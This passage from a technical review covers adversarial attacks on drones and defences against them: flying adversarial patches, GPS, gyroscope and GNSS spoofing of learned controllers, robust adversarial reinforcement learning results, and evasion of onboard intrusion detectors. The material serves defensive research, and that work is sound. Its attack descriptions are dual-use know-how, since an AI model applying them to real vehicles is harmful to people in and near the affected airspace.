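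Deng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helped to some extent against IT-FGSM and Opt, but in their results it consistently reduced the attack's success rate only for IT-FGSM. On the VGG16 network, Opt succeeded more often after every kind of retraining. Even training on an attack's own examples hardly helped, and the universal Opt attack still succeeded on essentially every image. IT-FGSM was also by far the weakest attack. It changed each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas AdvGAN could change a pixel by 0.3.

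More recent work confirms that gradient-sign attacks such as FGSM are a poor test of steering networks. *UniAda* (2026) presents a universal attack that targets steering and acceleration together. On simulated video, it shifted one driving model's steering by an average of 29.2°. FGSM shifted it by only about 1°, so a defence tested only against FGSM would have had little error to correct.

Attackers without access to the steering network did much worse. When Deng and colleagues computed alterations on one network and tried them on another, one combination succeeded 30% of the time and all the others less than 10%. The roof patches in the ARMOR-aerial tests transferred far better, probably because the fine-tuned detectors were derived from the one the attacker had used. The same kind of patch reduced the confidence of a fine-tuned YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector with a different design,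 only from 0.66 to 0.55.

The Tian and Deng studies scored single images, so they don't show where the vehicle would have gone. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, tested the attack in flight. Their victim was a small drone that estimates a person's position from its camera and follows them. A second drone carried printed patches into its view, each computed to make the network report a position the attacker chose, so the attacker controlled the direction of the error as well as its size. The aim was to pull the victim onto a set path. The victim was on average 0.57 metres from that path with only the person present, and 0.34 metres from it with the attacking drone there too. Part of the improvement came from the person's own route, which happened to draw the victim towards the path in the second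 half of the flight. The attacker also had to fly slowly because the patches caused drag.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues did not test any defences. Adversarial training would need labelled images from the drone's own camera, which can be very scarce. The data for the version of DroNet for palm-sized drones include about 39,000 images with steering labels, none of them from the drone's camera. The 1,300 images from that camera have only collision labels.

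## A quadcopter's controller under sensor tampering

Even a drone that doesn't use a camera depends on sensors that an attacker can disturb from outside. False satellite signals shift its GPS position, sound can disturb its gyroscope, and electromagnetic interference can change its compass reading. The false readings go straight to the controller. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) call this kind of tampering a physical attack in *SpecGuard*.

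### From a false reading to the motors

A quadcopter steers only by changing the speeds of its four rotors. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, derives the drone's motion from these speeds. Each rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed. When the speeds are equal, the drone stays level and the thrust points straight up. Speeding up the rotor on one side tilts the drone, and part of the thrust then pushes it sideways. A drone that holds its height at a tilt of θ accelerates sideways at g · tan θ, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 5° that is about 0.86 m/s², which would carry it nearly 4 metres in three seconds without air resistance.

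A conventional controller has two nested loops. The outer loop compares the drone's position with its target and calculates a desired tilt. The inner loop compares that tilt with the measured one and sets the rotor speeds. Suppose the drone is hovering on target when an attacker adds 5 metres to its GPS reading along one axis. The outer loop calculates an error of 5 metres and sets a tilt to correct it. The drone flies 5 metres the other way and stops, because the false reading now matches the target.

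False orientation readings affect the drone faster. If the tilt estimate is wrong by 5°, the inner loop holds the drone 5° off level and it begins to slide at once. The outer loop can correct a steady error because the GPS reading shows the slide, but an error that swings back and forth may tip the drone over before the slower outer loop has any effect.

### Learning to fly by reward

Reinforcement learning replaces some or all of these hand-designed rules with a policy, a neural network that takes the drone's state as input and outputs a command. The policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each step the simulator computes a reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

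E [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. For a drone flying to a goal, the reward typically rises steeply near the goal, with deductions for tilting too far or changing commands abruptly.

According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), such policies have achieved state-of-the-art results in autonomous drone racing, but engineers typically train them in advance and leave them fixed in flight. Any resistance to false readings therefore has to come from training. A simulator makes this possible because it tracks the drone's true position, so it can give the policy a false position and still base the reward on the true one.

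### Training against an opponent

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) adds a second learner to the simulation. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let an opponent push on the simulated robot and gave it the negative of the controller's reward, so that it gained exactly what the controller lost. With μ for the controller's policy and ν for the opponent's, the aim is

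max over μ of min over ν of E [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

This is the same idea as adversarial training of a classifier, with reward in place of loss. The program holds the opponent fixed and improves the controller over many simulated runs, then holds the controller fixed and improves the opponent, and repeats. The budget is the maximum force the opponent can apply.

PGD searches for the most harmful change to a single input, whereas an RARL opponent learns which push does the most harm over the whole run, without needing gradients from the controller. In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the opponent pushed in the direction of travel. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the cart could have slowed down.

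Training against an opponent usually reduces an image classifier's performance in undisturbed conditions, but it did not consistently do so for these simulated robots. The best RARL policies earned more reward than the best ordinary ones on two robots and slightly less on two others. They also coped better when the robot's weight or the ground's friction differed from training, which was the method's original purpose. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies a similar idea to errors in an aircraft's aerodynamic model. Under the worst errors an opponent could find, its learned controller strayed 2.77 metres from the path on average, against 5.96 metres for a conventional one.

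The opponent's strength is hard to set. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the opponent kept knocking a simulated walker into positions from which it couldn't recover, so the walker spent much of its training in falls from which it learned little. Results improved when the opponent eased off whenever the walker was close to falling. Curriculum training, which others have tried for drones in air traffic, instead makes the opponent stronger in stages.

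Pushing a robot is also a different attack from falsifying its sensors. The controller still receives the true state after a push and can react to it. A forged reading doesn't move the robot, but it makes the controller respond to the wrong position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained opponents that alter only what the policy observes.

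### A teacher with the details of the attack

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared RARL with a method that has no opponent. Its controller, called ARMOR-flight to distinguish it from ARMOR-aerial, uses privileged information, meaning facts available in simulation but not in flight.

Training has two stages. In the first, a network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's state and the details of any attack: which sensor is affected, the corrupted values, the size of the bias and how long it lasts. If the attack adds a GPS bias of −5 metres along one axis for 10 seconds, for example, subtracting that known bias gives the true position. The encoder compresses its inputs into a summary of 20 numbers with an estimate of their uncertainty. The flight policy learns by reinforcement learning, with this summary as its only input.

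A real drone has no direct information about which of its sensors is giving false readings, so the second stage trains a student encoder that receives only the last 200 steps of the drone's state estimates. The student is a recurrent network, a type that carries information forward from one step to the next. Its training loss penalises differences between its summary and the teacher's, differences between the commands the policy issues from each, and mistakes in identifying the type of attack. The policy doesn't change. In flight, the student replaces the teacher in supplying the summary.

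ARMOR-flight is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because its simulated attacks follow set patterns, such as a drift or an oscillation, with no search for the pattern that would most harm the current policy. Without that search, training takes fewer simulator steps. RARL needed nearly 1.2 million to reach a reward of about 2,100, whereas the policy with the teacher encoder reached it in under 600,000, and the version with the student converged at a similar rate. Dash and colleagues do not say whether the student's count includes the teacher's training, which has to come first.

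Other groups have used privileged information against ordinary disturbances. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller first trains with the exact forces acting on the drone as an input, then uses a learned estimator's output instead. *RAPTOR* (2025) transfers the skills of privileged teachers to a student with only 2,084 parameters, small enough to run on the ten real quadcopters used for testing. These results suggest that the approach can work outside simulation, although neither study included an attacker.

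### Five sensors under attack

Dash and colleagues tested the controllers on one simulated quadcopter flying to randomly chosen goals. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. Each attack added a false bias to one sensor for up to 30 or 60 seconds.

| Sensor | Added bias | RARL success | ARMOR-flight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | drift, 1–20 m | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | oscillation, 1–90° | 78% | 83% |
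| Accelerometer | oscillation, 0.5–1 m/s² | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer (compass) | random, 10–90° | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (measures sideways motion) | random, 0.1–0.5 m/s | 83% | 90% |

RARL averaged 83%, and neither it nor ARMOR-flight crashed. Dash and colleagues give ARMOR-flight's average as 88%, although its five rates average 87.4%. Both controllers did far better than an ordinary learned policy, which crashed on every mission under the GPS and gyroscope attacks, and a hybrid of learned and conventional control, which averaged 42%. So adversarial training worked well here. The paper doesn't give the number of flights behind each percentage. If there were 100 per sensor, a five-point difference between RARL and ARMOR-flight could easily be chance, though ARMOR-flight did lead on all five sensors.

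The difference between RARL and ARMOR-flight was clearer under a slowly growing GPS bias. Dash and colleagues increased the bias either continuously or in small steps, keeping it within the range of the earlier attacks. RARL's success rate fell to 63.2%, and it crashed in 18.4% of missions. ARMOR-flight succeeded in 80.7% of missions and never crashed. However, its average position error rose from 0.1 metres under the ordinary GPS attack to 3.2 metres, against a 5-metre margin for success.

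### What a history reveals

ARMOR-flight's use of past readings probably explains much of this difference. A GPS reading zₜ is the sum of the true position xₜ and the bias bₜ. A reading of 12 metres could mean a true position of 12 and no bias, or a true position of 7 and a bias of 5. Nothing in the number itself distinguishes the two. Over a period of time, however,

zₜ − z₀ = (xₜ − x₀) + (bₜ − b₀)

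and the drone's speed measurements provide a separate estimate of xₜ − x₀, the distance it really moved. Subtracting that leaves the growth of the bias. Suppose the bias grows by 5 centimetres per second and the drone takes ten readings a second. Between two readings the bias changes by 5 millimetres, which disappears in the normal noise of GPS. Over 200 readings it changes by a metre, and that is large enough to notice if the speed measurements are reasonably accurate.

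The same equation shows two cases in which a history doesn't help. If the bias was present when the record began and has stayed constant, bₜ − b₀ is zero. If the attacker also forges the speed readings to match the false positions, the subtraction again gives zero. In both cases the history is identical to that of an untampered flight along a different path, so training can't help.

Averaging is a simpler way to use past readings. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared seven defences that process a policy's inputs during use, and found that averaging the last three readings performed consistently well in a simulated lunar lander and a driving task. Averaging removes brief disturbances but would do almost nothing about a steady bias, because the average of readings that are all 5 metres off is also 5 metres off.

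Zhang and colleagues show the value of memory in a small grid world with a target and several traps, where an opponent could shift the reported location by one square. A policy that responded only to the reported square was perfect without the opponent but repeatedly ran into traps with it. A controller with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward. They then tested memory on simulated robots, where its effect can be separated from that of adversarial training. The table gives each policy's reward under the most harmful of six kinds of attack on its readings.

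| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, memory | Learned opponent, no memory | Learned opponent, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| Half-cheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory alone helped little, and it made results worse on the half-cheetah. Combining memory with a learned opponent gave the best result on all four robots, although rewards varied widely between runs.

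This complicates the comparison between RARL and ARMOR-flight. Pinto and colleagues' original controller had no memory, and Dash and colleagues don't mention adding memory to their version. If it had none, some of ARMOR-flight's advantage on slow biases may come from its 200-step history rather than from the teacher. RARL with a recurrent network would have been a more informative baseline.

### Attacks on a sensor outside the training set

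Dash and colleagues also trained each controller on attacks against a single sensor and tested it on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | RARL success | RARL crashes | ARMOR-flight success | ARMOR-flight crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

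RARL's protection almost vanished. Its perturbation set contained false values for only one sensor. Such training might even make attacks on the other sensors more harmful, because a controller trained with an unreliable GPS may learn to rely more on those sensors, including the gyroscope that the next attacker forges. This is a guess, since the experiment doesn't show which readings the policy relied on.

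ARMOR-flight transferred much better, but its mission success rate under gyroscope attack still fell from 83% after training on all the attacks to 60% after training on GPS attacks alone. Dash and colleagues credit the better transfer to the encoder's summary, whose uncertainty estimate lets the policy change its behaviour when an attack is unfamiliar, but they didn't test the controller without that estimate. Forging a second sensor lowered success further, to 50% and 55%, which they attribute to compounding errors. The second forgery also removes one of the readings that could have exposed the bias in the first sensor.

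Developers could train the controller against tampering with every sensor, but they would have to cover a very large number of cases. *SpecGuard* gives the example of a GPS bias of up to 50 metres in either direction on each of three axes. Training would have to cover that range during take-off, cruising, turning and landing, and then do the same for every other sensor.

### How much the comparison can bear

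All of ARMOR-flight's results come from one vehicle model in one simulator, and its designers ran the RARL baseline themselves. They describe RARL as training against sensor perturbations, although the opponent in the original RARL applied forces. They give few details of the version they built, but the single-sensor training suggests that their opponent altered sensor readings. It is unclear how strong that opponent was or how carefully they tuned it, and Wu and colleagues' results show how much RARL depends on that.

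The tests also used preset attack patterns, and nobody trained an opponent against the finished ARMOR-flight controller. Such an opponent could do much more damage. On the simulated ant, an ordinary policy earned a reward of 5,687 without interference and 4,934 under an older attack designed for such policies. With the same budget, Zhang and colleagues' learned opponent cut the reward to −872 by making the ant walk backwards. RARL has at least trained against an opponent that adapts, so testing both controllers against a learned opponent could narrow ARMOR-flight's lead or reverse it.

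Adversarial training has done better in combination with other methods than RARL has on its own. *SpecGuard*, an earlier system from the same laboratory, first replaces the readings of a compromised sensor with estimates based on the drone's history before the attack. Only a small error remains, so the controller and its opponent can train on a much smaller perturbation set. In simulation, the system completed 92% of missions under sudden attacks and 90% under gradual ones. On a real drone, with software inserting the false readings, it completed 90% of 20 missions without a crash. These figures aren't directly comparable with ARMOR-flight's, because *SpecGuard* relies on a separate detector to notice the attack and identify the compromised sensor.

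Robustness to false readings also gives little protection once an attacker can change the commands themselves. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) retrained ARMOR-flight for attacks that overwrite a command in the drone's memory after the policy has computed it. Training took about 10 million steps and fluctuated widely, so the earlier saving in training time did not carry over. The retrained controller completed about half of its missions when the attacker altered one of the four command values and none when the attacker altered all four. It crashed every time under a slowly growing bias in the roll command. *ASGARD*'s own controller adds a small network that corrects each command just before it reaches the motors. It completed 95% of the single-command missions and 67% of those with all four altered. These results assume that the attacker can't change a command again after the correction.

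## Drone navigation in traffic under satellite-navigation spoofing

One part of a drone's software chooses a course, and the controller follows it. In shared airspace, the choice depends on the drone's position relative to other aircraft, and most drones get their own position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. In GNSS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. The drone then avoids traffic and heads for its destination as if it were at that position.

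### A false position among moving obstacles

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a navigation policy for a simulated drone to withstand spoofing. The drone starts near the point (0, 2, 5) and must reach (10, 10, 5.5), about 13 units away, while other aircraft cross the area on set paths. Those aircraft broadcast their positions and velocities. At every step the policy receives

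(g − p, o − p, v)

where g is the goal, o and v are the position and velocity of an obstacle, and p is the drone's own position according to its GNSS receiver. The policy's output sets how strongly the goal attracts the drone, how strongly obstacles repel it and which way it turns around them.

Suppose the drone is at 4 on a straight line, with an obstacle at 6 and the goal at 10. The policy should receive distances of 2 and 6. If spoofing shifts the position reading to 3, the policy receives 3 and 7, the same values it would receive if the drone really were at 3. With no earlier readings, radar or camera to check against, the policy can't learn to recognise the spoofing. At best, training can make its commands work reasonably well despite the wrong position reading.

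### Training against bad commands

The defence starts from an action-robust policy, which trains alongside an opponent that interferes with its commands. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, mix the two in a fixed proportion:

a = (1 − α) · a_drone + α · a_opponent

As in RARL, the opponent's reward is the negative of the drone's, but here the opponent alters the drone's commands instead of pushing on the vehicle. The parameter α is the opponent's share of each command, so at α = 0.1 it controls a tenth. Panda and Guo trained policies with α from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that a larger α made the final rewards more erratic.

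No single value of α worked best against false observations. Panda and Guo altered what each policy observed and measured how far its estimates of future reward moved from those of an ordinary policy in normal flight. The α = 0.2 policy's estimates moved least with an attack budget of 1.0, while the α = 0.3 policy's moved least with budgets from 1.5 to 2.5. They therefore built a system that switches between policies in flight. Under a 50-step PGD attack, it produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than an adversarially trained policy, where a conflict means coming too close to an obstacle. When they spoofed position with a random bias of 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step, the switching system earned notably more reward than two fixed action-robust policies.

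### Raising the budget in stages

Panda and colleagues instead kept one policy, with α = 0.1, and trained it further on false observations. Their method works on the critic, a second network that the training program uses to judge the policy. The critic's output Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after command a in situation s. One step later, the program can compare this estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

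TD error = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward for the step, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and command. Suppose the critic's estimate is 5.0, the reward is −0.5, and the estimate for the next situation is 5.2. With γ = 0.99, the error is −0.5 + 5.148 − 5.0 = −0.352, so the critic's original estimate was a little too high.

Attacks can falsify observations in many ways, but Panda and colleagues reason that the effect on the drone always passes through these value estimates. If the TD errors keep the same overall pattern while the training attacks grow stronger, the policy should also cope with an attack of a different kind. They compare patterns with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which the values in one set have to move to match those in another. For two sets of N errors, the program sorts both and averages the gaps between values of equal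 rank:

W₁ = (1/N) · Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

The sets (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7), for example, are (0.2 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.17 apart.

Each stage of the curriculum goes as follows:

1. The program computes false observations with ten PGD steps. The budget is 2.0 in the first stage.
2. It draws 128 recorded steps with false observations, computes the critic's TD errors on them, and measures their Wasserstein distance from 128 errors stored from the previous stage.
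3. It adjusts the critic to reduce that distance, then updates the drone's policy and the opponent as in action-robust training.
4. After a set number of simulated flights, it stores the new errors as the reference and raises the budget by 0.25.

Thirteen stages take the budget to 5.0. The whole curriculum took 2.35 hours on one workstation graphics card and adds no computation in flight.

Some details of the procedure weaken its logic. The program squares the errors before comparing them, so it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equal. During the curriculum, the critic is trained only to keep its errors distributed as before, so it doesn't have to predict rewards correctly. Panda and colleagues also define the PGD attack on the policy of an ordinary agent instead of the agent in training, an approach that gave weaker protection in image recognition.

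### What the guarantee assumes

Panda and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm an unfamiliar attack can do. Leaving out terms for the complexity of the policy and the number of test flights, it has the form

|return under the new attack − return at the last training stage| ≤ C · δ

where the return is the total reward of a flight, C is a constant, and δ is the Wasserstein distance between the TD errors under the new attack and those at the last stage. If the errors hardly change, the return should hardly change either.

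The proof assumes that rewards and value estimates vary smoothly with the observation, and that stronger training attacks never raise the expected reward. It also assumes, less plausibly, that similar TD errors imply similar movements of the drone through its surroundings. The standard theorem shows only the converse, that similar movements give similar TD errors if the error depends smoothly on the movements. The assumption fails whenever different situations produce the same error. For example, the TD error is zero whether a critic correctly predicts a crash or a safe arrival. So the bound holds only under an extra condition, which Panda and colleagues assume without establishing it.

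They measured whether the smoothness assumption held, but with a budget of only 0.25, an eighth of the smallest budget in the curriculum. The estimated constant for the action-robust critic was about 6 in normal flight, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary critic, and a larger constant loosens the bound. They give no value of δ for their spoofing tests, so the bound can't be compared with the results. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) simulated an undefended policy and found spoofing attacks that made most missions fail while the TD errors of single steps still overlapped considerably with those of normal flight.

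### A constant false position

The case for the curriculum therefore depends on its test flights. In the main test, the attacker added a constant bias to the drone's position for the entire flight, an attack that was not used in training. Panda and colleagues flew 100 missions and counted a mission as complete if the drone reached its goal within 500 steps. They repeated the test with different amounts of traffic.

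| Policy | Alterations in training | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Mixed-in commands, then false observations with a rising budget | about 99–100% |
| Ordinary (DDPG) | None | more than the best robust baseline, far fewer than the curriculum |
| PR-MDP | Opponent sometimes takes over the command | about 20–24% |
| NR-MDP | Opponent's command mixed in at every step | almost none |
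| SA-MDP | False observations, with a budget of 4.0 | almost none |
| Adversarial meta-learning | False observations at five strengths from 0 to 5 | almost none |

DDPG is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands, and the other policies build on it. With 100 flights per condition, the gap between 24% and 99% is too large to be due to chance.

The ordinary policy did better than every robust baseline. For PR-MDP and NR-MDP, this is probably because they were trained against a different type of alteration. Their opponent altered commands but left the position reading accurate, so the best response was to trust the reading and correct course firmly. Under spoofing, the commands are intact but the reading is false, so firm corrections based on it are a mistake. Panda and Guo saw a similar pattern in their own spoofing test, where the rival policies overcompensated.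 Adversarial training against the wrong type of alteration can therefore leave a policy worse off than no adversarial training.

That explanation doesn't work for SA-MDP and the meta-learning policy, which did train on false observations. Their budget may have been too large. SA-MDP penalises a policy for changing its command when the observation shifts within the budget. If a budget of 4.0 is in the same units as the 13-unit course, the policy learns to give much the same command whether the goal is 2 units ahead or 2 units behind, and would rarely reach it. Panda and colleagues don't make the scale of the budget clear, so this remains a guess. Short training is another possible cause. SA-MDP trained for either 40 or 100 episodes (the paper gives both figures), while the curriculum policy started as a fully trained action-robust policy and went through many further stages.

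The constant bias also partly resembles the attacks in the training curriculum, although it is called "unseen". PGD could change every number in the observation by up to the budget, and a position bias shifts the goal and obstacle vectors by the same fixed amount. If that amount is below the budget, the spoofed observation lies inside the perturbation set. Panda and colleagues state a size for only one constant bias, 0.05 units, in a comparison of training stages. On the same scale, that is a fortieth of the smallest curriculum budget. The spoofing differs from the training attacks mainly in that the bias always points the same way, whereas PGD can choose a new direction at every step.

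Persistent spoofing can keep a drone from reaching its goal. A drone that relies on the false position misses its target by the size of the bias, like the hovering quadcopter with a false GPS reading. It may then circle the wrong spot until its 500 steps run out. The baselines could evidently fly the course, since most of them reached the goal in a second test where the spoofing acted only near obstacles.

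### Spoofing that hides obstacles

In that second test, the attacker moved the drone's apparent position directly away from the nearest obstacle. With the full bias of 8 metres, a drone 10 metres from another aircraft would calculate the gap as 18 metres and be less likely to turn. The bias started only when the drone came near an obstacle, and limits on the bias's speed and acceleration kept it gradual, as a real spoofer's bias would have to be to pass a receiver's consistency checks.

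Most policies still reached the goal, so Panda and colleagues compared how well they flew. The curriculum policy earned the highest reward at every traffic density. Its median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline's. It also had the smallest gap between its perceived and actual closest distances to an obstacle.

Panda and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a more accurate internal picture of the danger. But the policy cannot correct its position, and the attacker determines the error in the reading. More likely, the curriculum policy spent less time close to obstacles, where the attack is active. The bias takes time to build up, so it stays smaller for a drone that passes quickly or keeps its distance. That behaviour would still be useful under this attack, but not against a spoofer who starts earlier.

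### Arrival, safety and the choice of training stage

Panda and colleagues warn against reading the completion rate as a measure of safety, because a drone can reach the goal within 500 steps without avoiding the traffic. They report numbers of conflicts only for versions of their own policy, in a test with eight moving obstacles and the 0.05-unit bias. In that test, the action-robust policy from which the curriculum started had the most conflicts on average. They don't show whether the curriculum policy also had fewer conflicts than the ordinary policy or the other baselines, and this is the most important missing result for a system meant to keep aircraft apart.

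Panda and colleagues did not train on spoofing, but they used the same spoofing test to choose which policy to report. The curriculum ran to a budget of 5.0, and they compared the versions saved at 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 under spoofing. They kept the one from 4.0 because it had the lowest median number of conflicts and varied least. For a strict test of transfer, they would have chosen the version on PGD attacks alone and used spoofing only at the end. The choice probably made little difference to the main result, since the three versions had similar average conflicts and rewards.

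It is less clear which part of the method produced the gain. The curriculum kept TD errors closer to their normal pattern than the starting policy did under PGD budgets from 1.0 to 5.0, as intended. However, no experiment raised the budget without the Wasserstein step, so the gain might come from the false observations alone. Panda and colleagues did vary the budget increment, and 0.25 gave higher rewards than 1.0 or 2.0. But the smaller increment also meant more training, because each stage had a set number of flights and there were 13 stages instead of four or two.

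All of these experiments ran in a simulator that moves the drone directly at the velocity the policy's output implies, without modelling motors, wind or an onboard filter that combines GNSS with motion sensors. The 100 flights per test measure how results vary between flights, and Panda and colleagues leave independently repeated training runs to future work. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from one run to the next, so repeating the curriculum training might not reach 99% again.

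### Keeping many aircraft apart

If spoofing affects only one drone, it still receives true positions from other aircraft, but if spoofing affects a whole area, their broadcasts are false too. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for this situation in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. In their simulation, delivery drones fly along fixed routes that cross and merge, and each drone can only hold its speed or change it by about 2.6 metres per second at a time. Every drone applies the same policy to its own position and those of up to five others within 500 metres. A near mid-air collision occurs when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

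At each one-second step, the drone receives an adversarial observation instead of the true one with probability R. Positions can then be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis, the upper end of the errors that reflections from buildings cause in cities. Speeds can be wrong by 2 metres per second and headings by 5°.

Instead of running PGD, Zongo and colleagues compute the adversarial observation from a single gradient. If V(s) is the critic's estimate of future reward in situation s, and κ lists the maximum error of each number in the observation, the formula is

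s′ = s − κ · sign(∇V(s))

This is FGSM with a separate budget for each feature, used to lower the critic's estimate instead of raising a loss. It gives the exact minimum where V is linear, and for a smoothly curved V its error grows with the square of the budget.

Training has two phases. In the first, a policy and its critic learn from true observations, then stay fixed and serve as a teacher. In the second, a new policy trains on corrupted observations while R rises in stages from 0 to 0.5. The formula always uses the teacher's critic, so the attack doesn't shift as the new policy learns. Two extra terms in the loss stabilise training. One penalises the policy for choosing differently on a true observation and its corrupted version, and the other penalises it for departing from the teacher when the observation is true.

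Both the ordinary and the robust policy had almost no near mid-air collisions when their observations were true. This remained so for the ordinary policy until R reached about 0.25, and for the robust policy until about 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 near mid-air collisions per simulated episode over 100 episodes, and the robust policy about 5. The robust policy needed the extra terms in combination. With the consistency penalty alone, near collisions were frequent even without corruption, and a policy trained only to stay close to its teacher deteriorated sharply once R passed about 0.5.

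Zongo and colleagues prove a bound here as well. The expected loss from corruption is at most

R · γ/(1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B)

where Q_max is the largest size a value estimate can have and B measures how differently the policy chooses on true and corrupted observations. With their γ of 0.99 and R = 0.35, the factor in front of Q_max · √(2B) is about 35. To guarantee a loss below Q_max, B would have to be under about 0.0004, a very strict requirement, and they don't report the value their policy reached. Unlike the TD bound, though, this one depends on something the training directly reduces.

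Even at R = 0.35, the corruption is relatively mild because each second's observation is corrupted independently. About two observations in three are true, and the chance of five false ones in a row is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. A real spoofer typically captures the receiver and then moves the reported position slowly and steadily away from the true one. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this and expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also compared the robust policy only with an ordinary one, so the results don't show whether their formula works better than PGD or random noise. Panda and colleagues' test is harder in terms of persistence because it uses a constant bias, although it involves only one spoofed aircraft.

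The formula's definition of the worst case is questionable too. It selects the observation with the lowest estimated value, and because the reward falls as aircraft get closer, that will usually be one in which traffic appears nearer than it is. If two drones are 150 metres apart, each could appear 60 metres closer to the other, so the gap would appear to be 30 metres. The drones would probably brake unnecessarily, which can cause trouble in dense traffic, but an attacker who wants a collision would make the gap look larger.

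### Correcting the observation in flight

In a follow-up study, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulate that more dangerous attack, in which the attacker exaggerates the distances between aircraft and makes approaching ones seem to move apart. The attacker falsifies the observations at every step, not just at a random share of them. The policy was trained only on true observations, and the defence acts during the flight.

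The filter assumes a limit on the position error and calculates the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. It moves each aircraft in a pair towards the other by the full limit and increases their closing speed. If the limit is 30 metres and two drones appear 200 metres apart along one axis, the filter treats them as 140 metres apart. The policy takes this worst case as its input and responds as it learned to in training, for example by slowing down.

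This reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. Zongo and Wei also used the same pessimistic picture to override any command from the policy that broke a hand-written safety rule, but that made almost no difference. They conclude that the policy's learned responses to traffic are worth keeping, provided its input is cautious.

The filter doesn't need to detect the spoofing, so it suits a steady bias that a policy can't recognise from its observations. But it needs a realistic limit on the error. Zongo and Wei assume at most 60 metres along each axis, and if a spoofer shifts a position further than that, even the filter's worst case can understate the danger.

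## Intrusion detection on board a drone

Zongo and Wei's filter works without detecting the spoofing. An intrusion detection system (IDS) has to detect an attack and raise an alarm, so that the drone or its operator can stop relying on a sensor, or land. Adversarial training should make the IDS harder to evade, but it should not cause false alarms during flights that are unusual but not under attack.

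### Telemetry and Wi-Fi traffic in one record

Much of the evidence comes from the Tello EDU, a small programmable drone. In *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues flew one over a mat 10 feet square, with markings that let the drone track its coordinates. One computer controlled the drone over Wi-Fi and logged its telemetry. A second recorded the Wi-Fi packets and, on some flights, carried out a false data injection (FDI) attack. The attack altered both the commands and the position reports, so that the reports reaching the controller showed the drone arriving where it should. In one flight the drone was actually 10 units off course, on a mat about 300 units across.

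Each record combines 31 physical features with 34 from the network. The physical features include position, tilt, speed, acceleration, barometric height, battery charge and the controller's commands. Four others are residuals from a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a moving object. A residual is the gap between the filter's prediction and the reported value. The network features include each Wi-Fi frame's length, type and sequence number, the hardware addresses of its sender and receiver, and the signal strength.

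An attacker who forges consistent telemetry may still leave traces in the network traffic. On false data injection (FDI) attacks with no further disguise, a support vector machine (SVM, a classical classifier) scored about 80% with telemetry or traffic features alone and 86.0% with both. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads records in sequence, scored about 96% with either set alone and 98.4% with both.

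### Five detectors with no defence

In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues trained five detectors on these combined records, then tried to evade them without access to their parameters.

For the transfer attacks, they trained the substitute model on a public dataset of 35 benign and 40 malicious Tello flights. They attacked it with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini & Wagner attack (C&W). BIM is PGD without the random start, and C&W looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's decision.

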